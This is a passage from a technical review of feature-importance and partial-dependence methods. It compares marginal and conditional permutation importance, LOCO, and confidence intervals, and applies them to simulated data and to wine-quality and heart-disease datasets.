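*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) repeated the ten-feature experiment, again with 2,000 training rows and 50 repetitions, but evaluated the models on new data. At a correlation of 0.9, the importance of $X_1$ and $X_2$ rose only for the random forest. For the neural network, it was about the same as with independent features. The network's mean squared error on new data was about 0.01, the same as the noise variance, so it had practically learned the true function. The forest's error was 0.12. The two papers used different software to train their networks, which may explain why only the earlier networks failed.

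The benchmark in this re-run is the true conditional importance, which for $X_1$ and $X_2$ is 0.033 at a correlation of 0.9. The linear regression's ordinary PFI stayed close to 0.167, the true marginal PFI, so it estimated marginal importance correctly. Borgonovo and colleagues treat any distance from 0.033 as a sign of a problem, but 0.167 and 0.033 differ because marginal and conditional importance are different estimands. Only the amount by which the forest's PFI exceeds 0.167 is an extrapolation error.

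Borgonovo and colleagues propose a remedy called restricted permutation, which extends the conditional sampling method of Chamma and colleagues. That method shuffles prediction errors, which can produce values outside a feature's observed range. To prevent this, restricted permutation first converts each feature to a normal distribution by matching quantiles, then converts the replacement values back to the original scale at the end. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new rows have the same distribution as the real ones if the features follow a Gaussian copula, as they do in this simulation. With restricted permutations, the linear regression and the neural network nearly matched the value of 0.033, and the forest's estimates varied more.

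They also analysed the Boston Housing data, which have 506 rows, 13 features and an outcome variance of 84. The forest was among the least affected models on these data. The most affected was a linear regression with all pairwise products, although it had the best test $R^2$, 0.92. Its ordinary PFI was about 220 for a zoning variable and 95 for the crime rate, and restricted permutations reduced these to 0.72 and 0.65. Products of features can become extremely large when permutation moves a row away from the data, while a forest never predicts outside the range of its training outcomes. So it isn't possible to say in general which learner extrapolates worst.

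### Testing for dependence by rescaling the PD curves

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, propose a test of whether the dependence between a fitted model's features is strong enough to matter. The test needs only the PD curves and one extra regression. They prove that, when features are independent, the sum of the centred PD curves is the model's best additive approximation. Rescaling each curve by a least-squares coefficient then can't improve the approximation, except by chance. If the rescaled curves reproduce the model's predictions better on held-out rows, the features must be dependent.

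The simulated data had 2,000 rows and eight normally distributed features, with the same correlation between every pair. The table shows how much rescaling increased the share of the model's variance that the curves explain, as a percentage of the original share.

| Correlation | Gradient boosting | Neural network | Random forest | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (five functions) | −0.1 to +0.3 | −0.3 to +0.3 | −4.1 to −1.5 | −0.4 to +0.1 |
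| 0.30 | +1.4 | +2.4 | +0.9 | +2.0 |
| 0.60 | +4.8 | +18.0 | +4.1 | +7.2 |
| 0.85 | +7.1 | +59.0 | +3.9 | +38.0 |

The gain rises with the correlation for most learners, but its size differs so much between them that a researcher would have to calibrate the test for each one. For a random forest, for example, independent features produce a gain below zero. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that smooth models gain more because they extrapolate to values that are too high or too low, which distorts the scale of their curves, whereas trees can't predict values outside the range of their training outcomes. They say they have not tested this explanation.

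A small gain doesn't prove that the features are independent. If a model is additive, its PD curves add up to the model exactly, so the gain is zero at any correlation.

A large gain from rescaling doesn't prove that the curves are wrong, either. One example is the true function $f(x) = x_1^2 + x_1x_2$, where both features are standard normal and their correlation is 0.85. Its exact PD curves, which have no extrapolation error, explain 76% of its variance. Rescaling them raises this to 96%, a relative gain of 27%, because the interaction $x_1x_2$ tends to rise and fall with $x_1^2$ when the features are correlated.

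Selbæk and Hammer estimate a loss of 1–2% from leaving the curves unscaled when correlations are typical of real data. Their results for 13 real datasets suggest a larger loss, since scaling raised the average share explained from 0.702 to 0.805, a relative gain of about 15%.

### What conditional sampling costs

Conditional sampling largely avoids extrapolation, but it changes the estimand. In the ten-feature simulation with a correlation of 0.9, the true conditional importance of $X_1$ is 0.033, below the 0.042 of $X_7$, even though the coefficient of $X_7$ is only half as large. $X_1$ and $X_2$ would rank just above the irrelevant feature because each can substitute for the other.

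Hooker and Mentch recommend also removing correlated features in pairs. In their simulation, the lowest achievable loss rises by only 0.017 without $X_1$ but by 0.32 without both $X_1$ and $X_2$.

The change of estimand is even more awkward for PD. If $f(x) = x_1$ and the correlation is 0.9, the conditional PD of the irrelevant $X_2$ is a line with slope 0.9. Hooker and Mentch consider cutting off each individual curve where the data end and averaging what remains, but warn that this could credit one feature with the effect of another. They suggest instead plotting the curves of an additive model that approximates the original model's predictions.

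Conditional sampling also adds a new source of error, the sampler that estimates the conditional distribution. Suppose the outcome model is correct and linear, with coefficient $\beta$ on the feature, and the sampler shuffles prediction errors without the conversion to normal values. The original value and its replacement then differ by two independent prediction errors, so the expected importance is

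$$2\beta^2 \cdot (\text{variance of the sampler's prediction errors}).$$

With two standard normal features, a correlation of 0.9 and $\beta = 1$, the best possible sampler has an error variance of 0.19, which gives the true conditional importance, 0.38. A heavily regularised sampler with a slope of 0.5 instead of 0.9 has an error variance of 0.35 and gives 0.70. A sampler that ignores $X_2$ gives the marginal importance, 2. In this setting, a poor sampler always makes the importance estimate too high.

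Intervals from refitting only the outcome model omit the sampler's error, because every refit uses the same sampler. Fitting a new sampler for each refit adds the sampler's variance to the interval, but not its bias.

On the Boston Housing data, Borgonovo and colleagues also tried a sampler based on knockoffs, which are artificial features designed to have the same joint distribution as the real ones. Both samplers have the same target if the features follow a Gaussian copula, but the first sampler gave the zoning variable an importance of 0.72 and the knockoff sampler gave it 54.

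According to Reyero Lobo and colleagues, shuffling prediction errors works in large samples if the sampler's regression converges to the truth and the part of the feature that the other features can't predict is independent of them. Normally distributed features meet the second condition, but a yes-or-no feature usually doesn't, because adding a shuffled error to a predicted probability can give values other than 0 and 1.

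### Leaving a feature out and retraining

Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) avoids extrapolation and needs no sampler, since each model predicts only for real rows. Under squared error, its true value is half the conditional PFI, so it has the same problem with correlated features that can substitute for each other.

It requires one extra training run per feature in each refit. For 50 features and 15 refits with fixed settings, this means training $15 \cdot 51 = 765$ models instead of 15. If each of these models repeats the tuning described earlier, which takes 251 runs, the total is 192,015 runs. A conditional sampler also needs one extra model per feature, but Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue that a simple model is often enough, because features tend to depend on each other in simpler ways than the outcome depends on them.

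The next table compares the three measures for least squares trained on 100 rows. The two features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9, and the noise variance is 1. The sampler is a linear regression trained on 100 separate rows.

| Measure | True value if the coefficient is 1 | Average estimate if the feature is irrelevant | Extra model per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal PFI | 2 | 0.085 | none |
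| Conditional PFI | 0.38 | 0.0002 | one that predicts the feature |
| LOCO | 0.19 | −0.01 | one that predicts the outcome |

The average LOCO value is slightly negative because the model without the irrelevant feature has one fewer coefficient to estimate and so predicts a little better. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that, for linear models with normal features, this bias falls as $1/n$ and the bias of conditional PFI as $1/n^2$. Conditional PFI does better because, as noted earlier, it needs only a valid model or a valid sampler, not both.

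### Tests and confidence intervals for the alternatives

Although these biases are small, it is still hard to test whether a conditional importance is zero. A good model's predictions hardly change when an irrelevant feature changes. The loss differences and their estimated variance then both shrink towards zero, so the usual normal approximation fails.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues propose two solutions. One is to add a small term to the estimated variance, and the other is to use a Wilcoxon test, which uses ranks to compare each row's loss before and after the replacement. With the true conditional distribution, the test's false alarm rate is exactly the intended rate. They prove that with an estimated distribution, it is at most the intended rate plus the total variation distance between the estimated and true distributions (the largest difference in the probability they give to any event).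 If the distance is 0.03, a 5% test raises a false alarm at most 8% of the time. However, a researcher can't compute the distance from the data, and small errors in each row can add up over a whole test set.

A linear simulation compared the methods on 100 normally distributed features. A quarter of the features were relevant, and neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.6. With the added variance term, conditional importance found more of the relevant features than the other methods did. All methods kept false alarms at 5% except a version of LOCO that computes the two losses on separate parts of the data. On breast cancer data with an added irrelevant feature, the variance term made the tests so conservative that they found nothing, while the Wilcoxon test found relevant features and kept false alarms under control.

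*LOCO-AdaMP* (Cheng and Zheng, 2026) presents a method for computing confidence intervals without separate test data or retraining. The method trains thousands of small models, each on a random subset of the rows and features. To leave out a feature, it averages only the models trained without that feature, and to get an out-of-sample prediction for a row, it averages only the models trained without that row. Training takes several rounds, and features that were important in one round appear more often in the next.

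Cheng and Zheng ran simulations with 50 features and between 200 and 2,000 rows. The 90% intervals reached their intended coverage in most settings, and in nearly all of them after Cheng and Zheng allowed for the error in their simulated target values. With 100 repetitions per setting, each coverage figure has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. In one setting, a weak relevant feature had a correlation of 0.9 with an irrelevant one. With 200 rows, the interval for the relevant feature often lay above zero, while the intervals from the competing LOCO methods included zero.

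Cheng and Zheng also prove that the coverage is right in large samples. They assume that outcomes and predictions are bounded, that each small model changes little when one training row changes, that there are enough rows and small models, and that the least important features were not sampled too often in earlier rounds.

These conditions are very strict. The required number of rows grows with $m^{8(T-1)}$, where $m$ is the typical number of features per small model and $T$ is the number of rounds. With the simulations' values of $m = 15$ and $T = 5$, this factor is about $4 \cdot 10^{37}$. For datasets of realistic size, the evidence for the coverage therefore comes from the simulations, not the theorem.

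The intervals concern a feature's importance to the trained ensemble, not its importance in the data-generating process.

### The case for marginal sampling

Marginal sampling shows how a model's predictions respond when one input changes and the others stay fixed. For a linear model, the slope of the PD plot equals the feature's coefficient no matter how correlated the features are, which isn't true of conditional PD. Ulrike Grömping has argued that PD plots are conceptually sounder than conditional plots or accumulated local effects plots.

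An auditor can learn how a model behaves from its prediction for an unusual applicant, even if no training row supports that prediction. But a PD plot can be based largely on such predictions. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024) show in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* that someone can make a model's PD plot misleading by changing its predictions for feature combinations unlike those in the data, while leaving nearly all its predictions for real rows the same.

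Marginal PD can also answer a causal question that conditional PD can't, if the back-door conditions that Zhao and Hastie point to hold. The other features must account for all common causes and must not include a consequence of the feature of interest.

Suppose doctors give higher doses of a drug to sicker patients, so that dose $X_1$ and severity $X_2$ have a correlation of 0.9, and the expected health outcome is $f(x) = x_1 - 2x_2$. If severity is the only common cause of dose and outcome, and the doctors measured it before treatment, the marginal PD of the dose has the correct causal slope of 1. The conditional PD has a slope of $1 - 2 \cdot 0.9 = -0.8$, which would suggest that the drug harms patients.

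The correlation between dose and severity makes the adjustment necessary but also hard to carry out. Estimating the effect of a high dose on mildly ill patients requires either data on mildly ill patients who received one or an assumption about the shape of $f$, such as linearity. Conditional sampling avoids this extrapolation, but it does not estimate the causal effect.

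## What analyses of real data show

Researchers don't know the true function behind a real dataset, so they cannot count how often an interval contains the truth. They can, however, analyse the same data with a single model and with refits, and see which conclusions change. Molnar and colleagues did this for wine quality in their 2021 preprint and for heart disease in the version published in 2023. Golchian and Wright reused the wine data in December 2025 to study missing values. All of these analyses used 15 refits.

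### Wine quality

The dataset contains 1,599 red wines, each with a quality score and 11 laboratory measurements such as alcohol content and acidity. Molnar and colleagues first compared three learners on 15 bootstrap samples. The random forest had a mean squared error of 0.342, compared with 0.425 for linear regression and 0.456 for a decision tree. The corrected 95% interval for the forest's advantage was 0.069 to 0.098 over linear regression and 0.071 to 0.158 over the tree. They then reused the 15 forests to compute PD and PFI.

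In a single forest, alcohol and sulphates had almost equal importance. Averaged over the refits, alcohol was clearly more important, and the two intervals did not overlap. Someone with only the single forest would have reported a tie, and its intervals could not have corrected this because they leave out learner variance.

The corrected intervals are probably somewhat too narrow. In the simulations with 1,000 rows, bootstrap intervals for the PFI of forests had about 90% coverage instead of 95%. If that holds here and the errors of the two estimates are independent, the difference between estimates whose intervals don't overlap is still at least 2.3 times its standard error. A more direct test would subtract the importance of sulphates from the importance of alcohol in each refit and compute a corrected interval for the 15 differences, as the preprint does for prediction error.

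The refits also widened the band around the PD curve for alcohol, especially at very low and very high alcohol contents. The forests' curves differed most there, presumably because few wines are that weak or strong.

The refits don't show whether wine quality itself depends more on alcohol than on sulphates. Density is another feature, and stronger wines tend to be less dense because alcohol is lighter than water. Shuffling alcohol alone therefore creates wines whose density doesn't fit their alcohol content. In Hooker and Mentch's experiments, forests overstated the importance of correlated features, and refitting a forest does not remove that tendency.

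### Heart disease

The second dataset has 918 patients, with features such as age, sex, cholesterol and type of chest pain. In five-fold cross-validation, Molnar and colleagues obtained Brier scores of 0.125 for a random forest, 0.130 for logistic regression and 0.258 for a decision tree. Predicting 50% for every patient would score 0.25, so the tree did worse than no model, which suggests a problem with its settings or with the calculation. The forest's lead over logistic regression was small, and the paper gives no interval for it.

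They used conditional sampling to avoid extrapolation. The sampler shuffled prediction errors for continuous features and used a classifier for categorical ones. They acknowledge that the intervals leave out the sampler's error, because they trained the sampler only once, on the whole dataset.

In both the single forest and the refits, the two most important features were the type of chest pain and the slope of the ST segment (part of each heartbeat's trace on an electrocardiogram, or ECG). The next two were cholesterol and the resting ECG in the single forest, but sex and the change in the ST segment during exercise in the refits.

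The paper ranks cholesterol second in one place and third in another. Third place fits the two rankings' agreement on the top two features. The second-place ranking may be left over from an earlier draft in the dissertation of Freiesleben, one of the lead authors. In that draft, the two rankings agreed only on the top feature, and the same sentence listed the single forest's second and third features.

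Only the top two features had importance intervals that excluded zero, both for the single forest and for the refits, so there was little evidence for either order of the lower-ranked features. Unlike in the wine analysis, the single forest's intervals were enough to show this.

A feature can be relevant even if its importance interval includes zero. The draft in Freiesleben's dissertation used only 296 patients, from Cleveland, and every importance interval included zero. Yet the forest's Brier score was 0.130, about half the score of a constant 50% prediction, so the features together must contain a lot of information about who has heart disease. Conditional importance measures only what one feature adds to the others. With so few patients, the intervals were too wide to distinguish these small contributions from zero.

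For age, the single forest's conditional PD curve rose steeply around 55 and had a small bump, which the paper places at about 50 in one section and about 55 in another. The bump was smoother in the average over the refits, and the band was wider. Molnar and colleagues attribute the bump partly to uncertainty in model fitting. This is plausible, but averaging can also blur a real bump if its position varies slightly between refits.

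For conditional PD, there is a check that needs no model. Averaging the expected outcome over all patients of a given age gives the average outcome at that age:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_j = x] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j = x].$$

The true curve is therefore the share of patients of each age who have heart disease, which a researcher can estimate by counting. In a group of 150 patients of similar age, half of whom have the disease, the estimated share has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Researchers can't check marginal PD this way when features are dependent.

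### Wine quality with missing values

Golchian and Wright removed 40% of the values from the wine data completely at random. They filled the gaps either with each feature's mean or by multiple imputation (MICE) with 40 completed datasets, and used the results from the complete data as a benchmark. They trained XGBoost with at most 20 trees and at most two levels of splits per tree. The table combines their prediction errors with those from the 2021 analysis, which also used bootstrap samples.

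| Learner | Data | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | complete | 0.342 |
| XGBoost | complete | 0.41 |
| XGBoost | multiple imputation | 0.42 |
| Linear regression | complete | 0.425 |
| Decision tree | complete | 0.456 |
| XGBoost | mean imputation | 0.48 |

Golchian and Wright's conclusion that imputation had little effect on predictive performance holds for multiple imputation but not for mean imputation, which raised the error by 17%. Mean imputation affected feature importance even more. The order of the features stayed similar, but the importance of alcohol was much lower than with the complete data, and that of sulphates was also lower.

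As in the simulations, mean imputation also made the intervals narrower than with complete data, so an analyst would have had more confidence in a worse estimate. Refitting could not reveal the problem because every refit used the same imputed values. With multiple imputation, the PD curve stayed close to the one from the complete data, and the intervals were generally wider.

The low prediction error under multiple imputation, 0.42, may be misleading. If the imputation used the quality scores, as it used the outcome in the simulations, the error would be higher for a new wine of unknown quality.

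With complete data, predicted quality rose with alcohol content up to about 12% and then levelled off. Mean imputation gave a similar curve between 9% and 12% but differed more at the ends, and it underestimated the quality of strong wines. In a linear model with independent features, mean imputation leaves the PD slope correct on average. XGBoost may have done worse because mean imputation moves many wines from the extremes to the middle. Splits at the extremes then reduce the training error less, and a model limited to 20 small trees may not make them.

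Even the levelling-off in the complete data may not be real. Trees tend to produce flat curves near the ends of a feature's range, and refits of the same learner would repeat the pattern. Fitting a learner that uses smooth curves would test this better than more refits.

### Intervals in other applied research

Molnar and colleagues cite six applied papers that put confidence bands around PD plots, including the fish biomass study from the first section. They say these bands either cover only Monte Carlo error or include learner variance without correcting for the data shared between refits.

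*Small effects of electric field on motor cortical excitability following anodal tDCS*, a study of weak electrical brain stimulation, uses percentiles of 10,000 bootstrap results, adjusted for bias and skewness, as the 95% bounds for its PD plots. Unlike the uncorrected interval for an average, the interval between these bounds does not shrink towards zero width as the number of bootstrap samples grows. If the bootstrap results are roughly normal, the bounds extend about 2 standard deviations to each side, compared with 1.73 for the corrected interval with 15 refits. For permutation importance, the researchers shuffled each predictor 1,000 times without refitting the model, which leaves out learner variance.

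*Modelling the distribution of the tick Ixodes ricinus in England and Wales* reports feature importance with confidence intervals from 25 shuffles of the test data. These intervals may reflect only the variation between shuffles.

The tick study also says its PD plots hold all other predictors at their means, which can give a different curve from PD. For the function $x_1x_2^2$ with independent standard normal features, setting $x_2$ to its mean of 0 gives a flat line for $X_1$, while the PD curve has a slope of 1.

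### Why good predictions do not settle the matter

The forest predicted wine quality better than the other two learners in the 2021 analysis, but its importance estimates could still be far from the truth. The data do not show how much of its 0.342 loss is noise and how much is excess loss.

Even a small excess loss leaves room for a large error in PFI. For squared error, with conditional sampling or independent features, the covariance formula and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality give

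$$\big|PFI_{\hat f,j} - PFI_{f,j}\big| \le \sqrt{2 \cdot PFI_{f,j} \cdot \text{excess loss}}.$$

Suppose a wine feature has a true importance of 0.1 and the forest has an excess loss of 0.05, about 15% of its total loss. The bound is then also 0.1, so the forest could miss the feature's importance completely. This worst case occurs in the worked example, $f(x) = 2x_1 + 3x_2x_3$, where a model that lacks only the interaction has an excess loss of 9. The bound for $X_2$ is $\sqrt{2 \cdot 18 \cdot 9} = 18$, and the model misses the entire true importance of 18. The bound does not hold for marginal PFI with dependent features.

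Models with similar accuracy can also rely on different features. Fisher and colleagues therefore suggest finding a feature's lowest and highest importance across a Rashomon set, which contains all models whose loss is close to the best. A simpler check is to compare a few different learners. For the heart disease data, logistic regression would be an obvious learner to compare with the forest, since it predicted almost as well. For the wine data, alcohol, sulphates and volatile acidity were the most important features in both the random forest and XGBoost. But both learners use trees and both analyses used the same wines, so the results could share errors.

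A biased model can still provide evidence that a feature matters. Let $M$ be the mean squared change in the model's predictions when the feature's values are replaced. Under the same conditions as before,

$$PFI_{f,j} \ge \frac{\big(PFI_{\hat f,j}\big)^2}{M}.$$

Held-out data are enough to estimate both quantities on the right, and the inequality holds however biased the model is. For example, the model that multiplies every prediction by 0.8 has a PFI of 6.4 for $X_1$ and an $M$ of 5.12. The lower bound is $6.4^2/5.12 = 8$, which equals the true importance. If a model's PFI is zero, the lower bound is also zero, so the feature may or may not matter.

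In the heart disease analysis, the intervals for chest pain and the ST slope were above zero. If the sampler was accurate, this is evidence that both features help predict the disease even when all the other features are known, whether or not the forest was biased. The interval for cholesterol included zero, so the analysis does not show whether cholesterol also helps.
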